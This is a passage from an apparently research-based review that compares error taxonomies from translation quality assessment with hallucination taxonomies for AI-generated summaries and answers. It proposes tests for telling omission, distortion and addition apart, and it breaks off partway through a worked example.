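The broad agreement extends beyond translation. Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed taxonomies of content errors in machine-generated text and found almost complete agreement on omission, addition and substitution as the main classes. As in translation, they found less agreement about the subtypes.

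RATE's merger makes some sense, because a translator who writes "injected" for "gave" has added information. But it groups this small change with an entirely invented sentence. Someone building a taxonomy for AI output will usually want to know how much the software invents, so it seems better to keep the two separate.

The schemes also disagree about terminology. MQM has a separate heading for terms that would be reasonable translations but are wrong for the subject or the client, and the Geneva framework treats such errors as a matter of suitability for the purpose. Popov and colleagues put terminology under mistranslation because they think a wrong term distorts the meaning. It often does, but a note that uses "heart attack" where the hospital requires "myocardial infarction" breaks a rule without misreporting anything, so the separate heading works better for measuring faithfulness.

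The frameworks also classify errors in names differently. Popov and colleagues list named entities among errors of form, along with grammar and style, while MQM classifies a mismatched name as mistranslation and Prieto Ramos's Geneva framework counts it as incorrect data. MQM and the Geneva framework suit AI output better. Writing "john smith" without capitals is a spelling mistake, but a note that attributes John Smith's test results to Jane Smith reports something false about two patients.

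### How many types to use

The W3C draft advises users to check "the fewest number of issues possible" that will meet their requirements. Annotators have to remember the definition of each extra type and may confuse it with others, so a type is worth adding only if someone will use the result. A hospital that would handle wrong dates and wrong doses in the same way could put them under one type.

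Popov and colleagues think MQM is already too complicated. They count 36 subcategories in its core version and about 200 in the full one, and argue that overlapping definitions force annotators into arbitrary choices. They give "date format" and "date/time" as an example of overlap, which seems only half right, because the names are similar but the W3C draft defines them differently. A date/time error changes the date, as when the German 09.02.09 (9 February 2009) becomes September 2 in English, while a date format error gives the right date in the wrong style. This difference matters for faithfulness, but the names are easy to confuse, especially for annotators working quickly. Popov and colleagues cite a median of 49 seconds per segment in earlier MQM annotation.

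RATE has ten error types and an "other" category. Popov and colleagues had thirteen professional linguists use it on English-to-Russian translations, and the linguists found an average of 4.66 errors per segment. A second group, using a method without error types, found 3.34. But the linguists using RATE were better qualified and took more than twice as long, so the comparison does not show whether the shorter list helped. Also, no one in the experiment used MQM's full set of types on the same translations.

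Lists can also be too short. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) examined annotations of customer service emails machine-translated from English into Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The annotators had used the translation company Unbabel's general error list, which suited European languages better. An expert linguist checked their work and found that 35.6% of the marked errors had the wrong type or should not have been marked. The figure was 59.4% for Korean and 7.2% for Traditional Chinese.

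Part of the reason was that the list had no type for some common errors. Annotators often labelled errors in Japanese and Korean particles, short elements that show a noun's role in the sentence, as preposition errors. They labelled errors in Chinese classifiers, which go between a number and a noun, as problems with determiners or other parts of speech. The same would probably happen with AI output. If software often attributes a doctor's words to the patient and the list has no type for this, one annotator might call it a mistranslation and another an addition, so the counts would not show how common this error is.

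Silva and colleagues added types for particles, classifiers and transliteration but cut the subtypes of mistranslation from ten to four. They merged wrong dates, numbers and unit conversions into "wrong named entity". The shorter list may work well for customer service emails, but clinical notes would need a separate type for numbers, because a wrong dose and a misspelt surname require different responses.

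Other adaptations change the rules for applying error types more than the types themselves. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset for Chinese languages, has nine error categories, including addition, omission, mistranslation and untranslated. The Korean scheme has the same four under accuracy, with instructions for text left in English. An English word in a Korean translation is a major error, or a minor one if it appears in parentheses after its Korean equivalent. Hashtags such as #MeToo should stay in English, so translating one counts as a mistranslation.

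Even error types with the same name may cover different errors. Unbabel, like Silva and colleagues, classes a missing function word, such as a preposition or pronoun, as an omission. Ye and Toral class it as a grammatical error in their 2020 scheme for English to Chinese translation. The same translation could therefore have more omissions under one scheme than under another, even if the annotators agreed about every missing word.

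## The error categories used in hallucination research, compared with the translators' categories

Translators mostly sort errors by whether source content was omitted, changed or added to. Some hallucination researchers instead sort them by where the wrong content came from, others by which part of the sentence is wrong, and others by whether the mistake can be found by checking the source or by checking facts about the world. The same sentence can therefore count as an addition under one scheme and a distortion under another.

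### Where the wrong content came from

Much of the early research on hallucination used systems that summarised news articles. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) sorted these systems' hallucinations by where the content came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that is not in the article. Paraphrases do not count as hallucinations, and neither does anything a reader could infer from the article.

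In one example, a system called someone a "former London mayor". This error was intrinsic because the system had wrongly combined words and ideas that were in the article. Another system added the first name "Nigel", which was an extrinsic error because the name was not in the article. The year "2016" was not in the article either, but it appeared in both a system's summary and the human-written reference summary, so people evidently add background knowledge too.

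Later researchers kept the names "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed what they meant. Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, give the example of a chat in which Lucas writes from an airport, but the summary places him at a train station. They label this error extrinsic because nobody in the chat mentions a train station. But several surveys call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if it can't be verified from the source. Under that definition, the error, which a translator would call a mistranslation, is intrinsic because it contradicts what Lucas wrote.

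*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses a third definition, in which extrinsic hallucinations conflict with reality or with the model's training data. Cossio also counts the omission of crucial details as intrinsic, although an omission need not contradict anything. Two studies that report rates of extrinsic hallucination may therefore have counted different errors. The definition based on contradiction is the closest to the translators' distinction between mistranslation and addition, so it is probably the best one for comparing the two traditions.

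### Which part of the sentence is wrong

A developer who learns that an error is intrinsic still doesn't know what went wrong in the sentence. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) addressed this with seven error types, based partly on a linguistic theory called frame semantics. The theory represents an event as a frame built around a predicate, usually a verb, that describes what happened. The frame also includes participants, such as the person who acted, and circumstances, such as the time and place.

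The table illustrates the types with an invented source: "Dr Patel cancelled the operation on Tuesday because the patient had a fever."

| FRANK type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The predicate | "Dr Patel performed the operation on Tuesday" |
| Entity | A main participant, or a detail about one | "Dr Lee cancelled the operation" |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | "Dr Patel cancelled the operation on Thursday" |
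| Coreference | A pronoun points to the wrong person or to nobody | "Dr Patel had a fever, so she cancelled his operation" |
| Discourse link | The connection between two statements | "The patient developed a fever because Dr Patel cancelled the operation" |
| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | "The patient was relieved" |
| Grammatical | The grammar is so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning | "Operation the fever cancelled have Tuesday" |

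Pagnoni and colleagues use "factuality" to mean agreement with the article, which translators call accuracy. A translator using MQM would record most of these examples as mistranslations. FRANK's finer categories are useful for errors such as a wrong "because", which a reader can easily miss when every name and date is correct.

However, FRANK's types are based on sentence structure rather than subject matter. A hospital counting wrong doses would probably find them mixed with wrong names among the entity errors, because a dose is a detail about a drug. MQM's separate types for numbers, names and dates suit that purpose better.

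Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers apply the error types to 2,250 news summaries, and 60% of the summaries contained at least one error. Entity and coreference errors were the most common in summaries of about three sentences, while out-of-article and entity errors were the most common in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The one-sentence summaries had no coreference or discourse link errors because the scheme defined these as errors between sentences. A list of error types based only on very short outputs could easily miss types that longer outputs need.

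### What happened when researchers merged the lists

By 2022 there were enough annotated datasets for researchers to try combining them. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) collected nine, mainly to test programs that detect errors. Four of the datasets recorded error types that the researchers could convert to a common scheme, which classified each error as intrinsic or extrinsic and by whether it lay in a noun phrase or a predicate. They added separate labels for sentences that were wrong as a whole.

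FRANK was the hardest dataset to convert. Its entity errors can be intrinsic or extrinsic, but Tang and colleagues needed one rule for converting them, so they classed them all as extrinsic. Its out-of-article errors can be in a noun phrase or a predicate, and they classed all of those as noun phrase errors. They checked a sample of converted labels by hand and judged over 90% correct overall, but FRANK's were the least accurate.

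FRANK and the dataset from the 2020 paper covered some of the same summaries, yet the mix of error types differed greatly after conversion. The two datasets also disagreed about whether some summaries contained errors at all, which no rule for converting error types can fix. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that one dataset labelled as consistent with the article and another as inconsistent, and 98 of these were conflicts between FRANK and the 2020 dataset.

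In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) later introduced FacTax, a method that gives a language model a short list of five error types to look for: predicate, entity, circumstantial, coreference and addition errors. They wanted a simple list, partly because models can use one more easily and partly because annotators of different datasets had followed different standards. They converted the labels again in the datasets that Tang and colleagues had already converted, adding a second conversion on top of the first.

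Suppose a FRANK annotator reads "Dr Lee cancelled the operation" and correctly marks an entity error. The first conversion makes it an extrinsic noun phrase error. The second makes it an entity error again, but also an addition error, because every extrinsic error counts as an addition in FacTax. The source does name a doctor, so a translator would say that the output changed a detail rather than added one. Similarly, a wrong date starts as a circumstance error, becomes an intrinsic noun phrase error and ends as an entity error.

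Xu, Su and colleagues acknowledge that the converted labels are noisy, but their list still seems to have helped a little. ChatGPT's average score across five kinds of text was 56.5 when the prompt only asked whether a summary was consistent, and 58.1 when it explained the five error types. A rough list may be good enough for prompting a model, but it is a poor basis for claims about which errors are most common.

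Zhu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using two separate labels, one for the part of the sentence that is wrong and one for whether the error is intrinsic or extrinsic. Someone who prefers a different scheme can then regroup the errors without guessing. They apply the second label only to entity, predicate and circumstance errors, but the principle could extend to other types. For example, an annotator of clinical notes could record that content was changed, and separately that the changed content was a dose.

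### Checking against the world as well as the source

People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a source, so a scheme designed for summaries does not cover all their errors. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore divides hallucinations into two broad classes. *Factuality* hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified. *Faithfulness* hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or are logically inconsistent. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same two classes.

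"Faithfulness" in this scheme is broader than accuracy in translation, because it includes following instructions.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, expanded the scheme into eleven types:

- **Instructions:** The output performs the wrong kind of task, or it breaks a requirement such as a length limit.
- **Input:** The output contradicts the input, adds baseless information or omits information.
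- **The output itself:** The output contradicts itself, or it is repetitive or disjointed.
- **The world:** The output gets a single fact wrong, confuses several facts, invents an entity or invents a claim about a real one.

Only the three types under "input" correspond closely to the translators' three classes. In one of HAD's examples, the user asks the model to correct a misspelt sentence about a dog barking at its foe. Leaving the foe out of the corrected sentence would be an omission, and adding that the foe was a squirrel on a branch would be baseless information.

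HAD's definition of omission depends on the task, much as MQM's depends on the specifications. Leaving something out is an error only when the task requires a complete account of the input. Xu, Hu and colleagues distinguish tasks such as paraphrasing, where the output should keep every detail, from tasks such as summarising, where it should keep the important ones. They link their omission type to "undertranslation", a term from earlier machine translation research. This could confuse translators, because under-translation in MQM means the output is vaguer than the source, not that something is missing.

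GPT-4o made most of HAD's examples by inserting an error of a requested type into a correct output, and a second step filtered out bad examples. The researchers then checked 1,240 of the remaining examples by hand, and about a third still failed to meet the definition of the intended type or the other criteria. If a model often fails to produce the type of error it was told to make, the distinctions between the types are probably quite subtle. These examples also contain only one error each, while real outputs can contain several that overlap.

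*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) based its categories on errors that a model made. An Arabic language model answered 4,000 questions about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, and experts marked each incorrect passage in its answers. The taxonomy has five main types and 22 narrower ones. Factual contradictions, such as a wrong person or date, made up 58.9% of the marked errors, poor use of evidence 27.4%, and fabrications 11.1%. The rest were faulty reasoning and useless answers.

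The proportions varied widely by subject. In science, 92.6% of the errors were factual contradictions. In Islamic knowledge, 60.9% involved poor use of evidence, which includes citing the wrong verse for a claim or attributing a statement to a scholar who did not make it. A taxonomy for religious or legal answers therefore needs detailed categories for citations, whereas one for science questions might not need them. The answers all came from one fairly small model, so other models may have different weaknesses.

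*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and sorts their errors by the stage at which they began: planning, retrieval, reasoning, interaction with people or tool use. An agent might misread a document during retrieval and then reason correctly from the mistake. Developers can use this kind of label to find the faulty stage, but a reader comparing the final answer with its sources usually can't assign it. In MQM's terms, it is closer to a root cause than an error type.

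### Two schemes for summaries

Some recent schemes return to outputs that have a definite source. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, sort departures from the source partly by whether readers would mind them:

- A *questionable* departure is one that people might reasonably disagree about calling a hallucination.
- A *benign* hallucination is clearly unsupported by the source, but common sense, logic or general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it.
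- An *unwanted* hallucination is any other clear hallucination. It is intrinsic if the source contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is neither supported by the source nor true.

Whether benign hallucinations count as errors can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues had people annotate 660 summaries by ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49.2% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate. When the researchers also counted questionable and benign hallucinations, its rate rose to 83.6%, which tied for seventh-lowest. These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose cases on which automatic detectors disagreed.

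To label content "benign", an annotator has to decide that it is an addition, that it is true, and that readers would accept it. MQM keeps these judgements separate. Bao and colleagues describe a source that says water has a smell and an output that says water is odourless. They call the output a hallucination even though it is true, but their definitions do not determine whether it is benign, because that depends on whether the reader wanted a correction or an accurate summary of the source.

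Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, designed ten error types for summaries of conversations. Two speakers may take turns explaining something that the summary puts in one sentence, and "I" and "you" have to become "the customer" and "the agent". Both changes create opportunities for error. Five of the types concern the conversation as a whole:

- The summary puts turns in the wrong order.
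- It leaves out a turn.
- It attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.
- It assumes something about a speaker's identity, such as gender.
- It presents something a speaker said as a fact. Ramnath and colleagues call this *viewpoint distortion*.

The other five concern what people said within a turn. The summary can link the wrong items, change the meaning, attribute an invented statement to a speaker, add an outside explanation, or leave out a detail.

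Ramnath and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8% of the summaries. Often a person began by explaining why they were asking, and the summary reported the explanation as fact. Hagar and colleagues found the same problem when AI tools dropped the attribution from opinions about TikTok. The Llama summaries contained no assumptions about identity, perhaps because the speakers were called only "Human" and "Assistant".

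Whether viewpoint distortion is an error depends on the task. Ramnath and colleagues consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but not in a conversation between a bank and a client. In a clinical note, "stopped aspirin in March" is normal shorthand for what a patient reported, but "was assaulted by a neighbour" could cause trouble if the note doesn't say that this is the patient's account.

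### Applying MQM to summaries

At least one scheme for judging summaries came directly from translation quality assessment. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) introduced PolyTope, an annotation method based on MQM. As in MQM, annotators mark individual errors and grade their severity.

The translators' error types had to change for PolyTope. According to Tang and colleagues' list of its labels, it kept "addition" and "omission" but replaced "mistranslation" with intrinsic inaccuracy, extrinsic inaccuracy and "positive-negative aspect". The last sounds similar to "opposite meaning" in Prieto Ramos's Geneva framework for legal translation.

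"Addition" seems to have changed its meaning too. PolyTope already had a category, extrinsic inaccuracy, for content from outside the source, so its additions were probably source content that the summary should have left out. Tang and colleagues treated them that way when they merged PolyTope with the other datasets. They counted summaries with additions, omissions or duplications as factually consistent because they thought these errors were unrelated to consistency. In translation, an unauthorised addition or omission is an accuracy error by definition.

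Both uses of "addition" make sense, since including an unimportant sentence from the source can be a mistake in a summary but not normally in a translation. But anyone using the term for AI output should say whether it means unsupported or unnecessary content. For example, a clinical note that includes the patient's remarks about the weather may be faithful but still need editing.

PolyTope also gives some idea of how long it takes to label errors by type. A skilled annotator needed two and a half to four minutes per summary, of which reading took two to three minutes and marking the errors took 30 to 60 seconds. If a nurse already has to read the whole consultation to check a note, labelling the errors may not add much time, though longer and messier outputs could take longer to annotate.

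Another adaptation, *Not All Errors are Equal* (2022), borrowed much less from MQM, taking accuracy, fluency and the severity grades. It describes a program that learns to score text from artificial errors, which the researchers created by dropping, swapping, inserting and replacing words. They considered the two categories general enough for other domains. The paper is weak evidence that MQM suits summaries or clinical notes, because deleting a word at random is quite different from leaving out a patient's allergy.

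### How the categories correspond

The table sorts each scheme's categories by the translators' three classes. It uses the contradiction-based definition of intrinsic and extrinsic. For HalluTruthQA-4K, where the model had no source, the experts' verified answer and evidence serve as the source. The last column contains categories that do not describe a departure from a source, or that could belong to more than one class.

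| Scheme | Omission | Distortion | Addition | No single equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* | None | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | None |
| *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, PolyTope | Omission | Intrinsic inaccuracy, positive-negative aspect | Extrinsic inaccuracy | Addition (probably of unnecessary source content), duplication |
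| Pagnoni and colleagues, FRANK | None | Relation, entity, circumstance, coreference, discourse link | Out of article | Grammatical |
| Tang and colleagues | None | Intrinsic noun phrase, predicate or whole sentence | Extrinsic noun phrase, predicate or whole sentence | None |
| *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | None | Context inconsistency | None | Instruction inconsistency, logical inconsistency, factuality hallucinations |
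| Zhu and colleagues | None | Entity, predicate, circumstance, coreference, link | Entity, predicate or circumstance, where the source has no counterpart | Others |
| Xu and colleagues, FacTax | None | Predicate, entity, circumstantial, coreference | Addition | None |
| Bao and colleagues, FaithBench | None | Unwanted intrinsic | Unwanted extrinsic | Questionable, benign |
| Xu and colleagues, HAD | Information omission | Contradiction with input | Baseless information | Two instruction types, two types internal to the output, four factuality types |
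| Ramnath and colleagues, DIAL-SUMMER | Missed turn, missed conversation | Wrong turn sequence, speaker misattribution, viewpoint distortion, wrong linking, changed meaning | Speaker identity bias, extrinsic conversation, extrinsic context | None |
| Bekhouche and colleagues, HalluTruthQA-4K | None | Factual contradictions, citation mismatch, wrong source attribution, false negation | Unsupported claim, over-specific addition, fabrications | Invalid inference, self-contradiction, irrelevant or unintelligible answers |

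Some of these placements are debatable, and all of them are based on the categories' definitions, not on how annotators would apply them. Still, the schemes for summaries mostly fit the translators' classes. All ten of DIAL-SUMMER's types fit, compared with three of HAD's eleven. HAD's other types are mainly for checking an output against instructions, facts about the world or the rest of the output.

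The table also suggests that the intrinsic and extrinsic split overlaps with the translators' classes. Under the definition based on contradiction, intrinsic errors are roughly distortions and extrinsic errors are roughly additions, but the split has no category for omissions.

### Is there a place for omissions?

Of the eleven schemes in the table, only PolyTope, HAD and DIAL-SUMMER have an omission type. The claim that many hallucination taxonomies label only content present in the output therefore holds for this group, though the group is a selection and not a survey of the field. Bekhouche and colleagues define 22 narrow types, but none covers an answer that leaves out something essential.

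The word "hallucination" is part of the explanation. It refers to something present that shouldn't be, so a researcher listing kinds of hallucination has no obvious reason to include missing content. Ramnath and colleagues do record missing content, but under "incompleteness" rather than "hallucination".

The annotation method also affects which errors get counted. Pagnoni and colleagues had annotators go through each summary sentence by sentence, decide whether each sentence was factual and then choose an error type. Only about 1% of the errors fell under "other", which the researchers took as a sign that their list was complete. But if a summary leaves out the only important fact in an article, there is no sentence for the annotator to mark. The low figure suggests that the list covers errors in what summaries include, but it isn't evidence about omissions.

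Omissions in summaries also call for caution, because most are intentional. Ramnath and colleagues found that 73.4% of their summaries left out at least one detail, but they call a standard that counts every missing detail extremely harsh. Under their other omission type, a summary only has to acknowledge each turn of the conversation apart from greetings, and 29.7% failed. They chose two fixed standards because which details are "necessary" depends on the user. A hospital with a written specification could use a standard in between.

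Leaving omissions out of the taxonomy creates a bad incentive, however, because a blank page contains no hallucinations and a very short note contains few. Among the answers Bekhouche and colleagues studied, 20.2% of those with at most five words contained a hallucination, compared with 56.1% of those with more than sixty. Harder questions may need longer answers, so length may not be the cause. But a developer who measured only hallucinations could improve the score by making clinical notes shorter, and the results would not show the missing allergies.

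### What do translators' lists lack?

Some common errors in AI output have no heading of their own in translators' lists. For example, none of MQM's seven main headings is specifically about citations or reasoning. But these errors often fit under an existing heading, so it doesn't follow that the lists have no category for them.

MQM partly covers fabricated citations. If an AI summary of a legal file mentions a court case that isn't in the file, the error would be an addition. If it gives the wrong name for a case that is in the file, the error is a mistranslated entity. These labels don't distinguish an invented case from other invented details, but a user could add a subtype.

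Citation mismatch is a more serious gap. Suppose an AI tool answers a question from forty documents. It correctly says that a clinic closes at five and cites document 7, but the opening hours are in document 12. The answer is accurate and omits nothing, so the only error is the citation. A taxonomy for tools that answer from documents needs a category for this error. Translators have had little need for one because they usually work from one source and don't cite it sentence by sentence.

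A separate category for logical inconsistency is less necessary when there is a source. If the source is consistent and a clinical note says both that a patient takes aspirin and that they don't, at least one of the statements must be a distortion or an addition. HAD's example of self-contradiction is a drink recipe that starts with white grapefruit and ends with red. The user had only asked for a signature drink, so there was no source to compare the recipe with, and the separate type was necessary.

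At least one old list, Barik's, also has a place for faulty inferences. In a DIAL-SUMMER example, a summary says that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry", which nobody had said. This error resembles Barik's relationship additions, but under MQM it would probably count as an ordinary addition.

Whether harmless background knowledge counts as an error is more a question of policy than of a missing category. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that true information from outside the source can improve summaries. MQM and the Geneva framework already allow for this, since neither counts an authorised or justified addition as an error.

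Under MQM, the client can decide before the work begins that explanations are welcome, whereas under FaithBench the annotator decides afterwards whether a reader would welcome them. MQM's approach is safer for clinical notes, because an annotator might accept a plausible background detail such as "No known drug allergies". FaithBench's approach suits chatbots better, because their users rarely write specifications.

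Translation researchers already have labels for garbled output, including "MT hallucination". After a pilot study, Freitag and colleagues added a "Non-translation" label for passages too garbled for an annotator to identify individual errors. Bekhouche and colleagues have a similar category for unintelligible answers.

A few categories are worth borrowing even though translators' lists could accommodate the errors they describe. Speaker misattribution and viewpoint distortion would be mistranslations in MQM, or perhaps omissions if the words "the patient said" disappeared. Naming them in a taxonomy for AI-drafted notes should help prevent the kind of mislabelling that Silva and colleagues found with Korean particles.

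## Telling omission, distortion and addition apart

Omission, distortion and addition are the three main classes in most translators' lists of errors. Once an annotator has paired each piece of the output with the matching piece of the source, every difference in content must belong to one of these classes. But annotators can reasonably pair the same two texts in different ways.

### Pairing the source with the output

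The annotator first breaks the source and the output into small units of meaning that a reader could check separately. "Dr Lee gave the boy morphine" contains at least three: a doctor gave the boy a drug, the doctor was Dr Lee, and the drug was morphine. The annotator then pairs each source unit with any output unit about the same point, and the two units in a pair are called partners.

- An *omission* is a source unit that the specification requires and that has no partner in the output.
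- An *addition* is an output unit that has no partner in the source.
- A *distortion* is a pair whose two units differ in meaning.

A required source unit with no partner in the output is an omission, an output unit with no partner in the source is an addition, and a pair whose units differ in meaning is a distortion. No other kind of difference is possible, because every required source unit and every output unit either has a partner or lacks one, and paired units either mean the same thing or don't. The classes can't overlap, because a unit can't both have a partner and lack one.

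An addition or change that the specification permits isn't an error. A summary may also leave out optional details, but any it includes must match the source.

A source unit can pair with more than one statement in the output. If a clinical note contradicts itself about whether a patient takes aspirin, both statements pair with the same remark in the consultation, but only the false one is a distortion.

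The argument works only if the units include the connections between facts. In one example from Ramnath and colleagues, a summary swaps the last two turns of a conversation. Each statement matches one in the conversation, but the order is wrong. An annotator therefore also has to count "this came before that" as a unit, along with claims about causes and about who said what. A citation to the wrong document is a distortion only if "this comes from document 7" counts as a unit.

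In *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) built a program that uses a similar idea to find omissions and additions in translations. The program deletes a phrase from the source and checks whether a translation model then assigns the existing translation a higher probability. If it does, the phrase probably has no counterpart in the translation. In one example, a German translation leaves out "after landing", and its probability rises when the program deletes those words from the English source. To find additions, the program swaps the two texts and deletes phrases from the translation.

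### Where judgement comes in

The argument doesn't specify how an annotator should divide the texts or decide which units belong together. Vamvas and Sennrich's program divides them by grammar. Each unit must be a complete branch of the sentence's grammatical structure, form an unbroken run of words, and contain a content word such as a noun, an adjective or a main verb. This is consistent, but it misses some small words that matter. "May" is an auxiliary verb, so the program never tests whether "may" alone is missing, although losing it can make a possibility read as a fact.

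It's harder to decide what counts as a partner. Vamvas and Sennrich asked two linguists for each language pair to examine passages that the program had flagged. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), a reproduction of this evaluation, explains that the linguists first decided whether a passage was wrong and only then chose a type of error. Their agreement on whether it was wrong, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.54 for English to German and 0.45 for Chinese to English. Their agreement on the type of error was lower, at 0.32 and 0.13.

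The linguists had more than three types to choose from, so the lower figures don't measure how well people can separate omission, distortion and addition. But the figures do suggest that two people can agree a passage is wrong without agreeing on what is wrong with it. The linguists also had an easier task than most annotators, because the program had already marked the passages. In *Translation-oriented Annotation System manual*, Granger and Lefer (2021) think finding errors is probably more subjective than labelling them. They cite an experiment in which ten language specialists checked the same learner's text and each found between 59 and 106 errors.

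Many of the passages flagged in Vamvas and Sennrich's study contained a different kind of error from the one the program reported. Of the words it flagged as additions in English translations of Chinese, the linguists judged 12.0% to be errors but only 1.2% to be additions. The program had probably often failed to match words that a linguist would match to something in the source and call mistranslated.

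Annotators also disagree about this boundary in summaries. When Tang and colleagues checked their merged datasets by hand, they found several errors that the original annotators had labelled intrinsic but they considered extrinsic, or the reverse.

Annotators can at least record how they paired the texts. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026), professional translators checked 225 machine-translated test items in nine languages. They marked the faulty words in the translation and, where possible, the corresponding words in the source. When both spans are recorded, a colleague who disagrees with a label can see whether the disagreement is about the pairing or the meaning.

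This doesn't remove the disagreement. Thellmann and colleagues compared the error spans that translators marked in the translations with those marked by several LLM judges. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an average F1 score of 0.55, where 1 would mean that it marked exactly the same errors. Thellmann and colleagues attribute the low scores to disagreement about what counts as an error and where an error starts and ends. Only one translator worked on each language, so we can't tell how closely two translators would have agreed.

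### A test for partners

One workable test is whether a reader can answer the same specific question from both texts. If the source says that a meeting took place on Monday and the output says Tuesday, a reader can answer "When was the meeting?" from either text but gets different answers, so the error is a distortion. A day given only in the output is an addition, and a day given only in the source is an omission if the specification requires it.

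The question has to name something that both texts mention. "What else happened?" would pair almost any two sentences.

Some automatic checkers already work in roughly this way. Zhu and colleagues describe programs that write questions about a summary and answer them from the source, programs that do the reverse, and programs that do both. An annotator needs to check in both directions, because questions about the summary can't reveal what it leaves out.

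### Hard cases

The table applies the test to cases that annotators could easily label differently. The recipe example comes from Ramnath and colleagues, and the others are invented. The table assumes that the specification requires everything in the source column.

| Case | Source | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced fact | "A steak and mushroom recipe" | "A steak and tofu recipe" | Distortion |
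| Lost detail | "The doctor prescribed morphine" | "The doctor prescribed a drug" | Omission |
| New detail | "A boy came to the clinic" | "A six-year-old boy came to the clinic" | Addition |
| False precision | "About 200 patients" | "203 patients" | Distortion |
| Dropped hedge | "The drug may cause nausea" | "The drug causes nausea" | Distortion |
| Dropped negation | "She does not take aspirin" | "She takes aspirin" | Distortion |
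| Correlation turned into a cause | "Coffee drinkers live longer" | "Coffee makes people live longer" | Distortion |
| Misleading omission | "Pain fell by 30% with the drug and 29% with a placebo" | "Pain fell by 30% with the drug" | Omission |

If a recipe summary replaces mushrooms with tofu, it seems better to record one distortion than an omission and an addition. A single correction fixes the error, and counting it twice would make a wrong ingredient look twice as bad as a missing one. If a summary drops a sentence about side effects and adds one about the price, there is both an omission and an addition, because the two sentences don't answer the same specific question.

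An output can also replace source content with nonsense. In *Critical error categories and examples*, a translation replaces an angry remark with meaningless filler, and the explanation calls this both a deletion and a mistranslation. A reader can't answer any question from the filler, so under this test the remark counts as omitted, not distorted. The annotator can record the nonsense separately as a language error.

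**Lost and added detail.** Both morphine sentences tell the reader that the doctor prescribed a drug, but only the source tells them which one, so the output has an omission. Naming codeine instead would be a distortion. By the same test, reporting "crushing chest pain" as "chest pain" omits how bad the pain was, while reporting it as "some discomfort" distorts how bad it was.

MQM has separate types for translations that are too vague (under-translation) or too specific (over-translation), but W3C's 2018 draft is inconsistent about where they belong. It lists over-translation directly under accuracy in one place and under mistranslation in another. The draft also does not count some of these differences as errors when the two languages divide up concepts differently. That exception rarely applies to an English summary of an English document.

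When a negation or hedge such as "not" or "may" disappears, the remaining sentence makes a different claim, so the error is a distortion even though a word is missing. In an example from the W3C draft, the source warns against giving more than 200 mg of a medicine, and the translation recommends giving more than 200 mg. The draft classes this as mistranslation, even though it notes that the negation "has been omitted".

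Granger and Lefer's manual, which teachers and researchers use to mark student translations, classes one lost hedge as a distortion and another as an omission. In the first, a draft agreement that could provoke a major conflict in the French source "will provoke a major row" in the English. In the second, "up to 27 people" becomes "27 people". The difference seems to be that the translator replaced "could" but dropped "up to". Dropping "up to" still changes the number of people reported, so it would be more consistent to call both distortions.

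**Causes.** If the source connects two facts and the output changes the connection, the error is a distortion. If the source mentions both facts without connecting them and the output adds "because", the connection is an addition. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the flights in a conversation are full because students are returning from holidays. The summary gives the students' return as the reason Vanessa will book a particular flight. A reader can answer "What did the students' return lead to?" from both texts, so this is a distortion.

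Sometimes a missing phrase makes the rest of the sentence false. One of Granger and Lefer's German sources puts the risk of death for infants with whooping cough at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. The French translation leaves out the whooping cough and gives the same risk for infants in general. Distortion is a better label for this error than omission, because a reader will be misled about which infants face that risk. The manual's label, omission, describes the change to the wording.

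The placebo example is different because the remaining sentence is still true, since pain did fall by 30% with the drug. Without the comparison, though, the reader can't see that the drug made almost no difference, so this is an omission, and possibly a serious one. A specification for a very short summary might not mention comparison groups, so it should include a general rule that a source unit is required if leaving it out would lead a reader to a wrong conclusion about something in the output. Annotators who apply the rule should have to write down the wrong conclusion, so that they don't use it against every omission they dislike.

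### A worked example

Suppose a model has to summarise this source: "The trial enrolled 212 patients in Lyon. Pain fell by 30% in the drug group. Two patients stopped because of nausea." The specification requires the summary to give the size of the trial, the main result and any side effects. The model produces this summary: "The trial in Lyon found that the drug cut pain by 50%, and doctors there now recommend it."

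| Source unit | Output unit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trial took place in Lyon | "The trial in Lyon" | No error |
| It enrolled 212 patients | None | Omission |
| Pain fell | "Cut pain" | No error |
| The fall was 30% | "By 50%" | Distortion |
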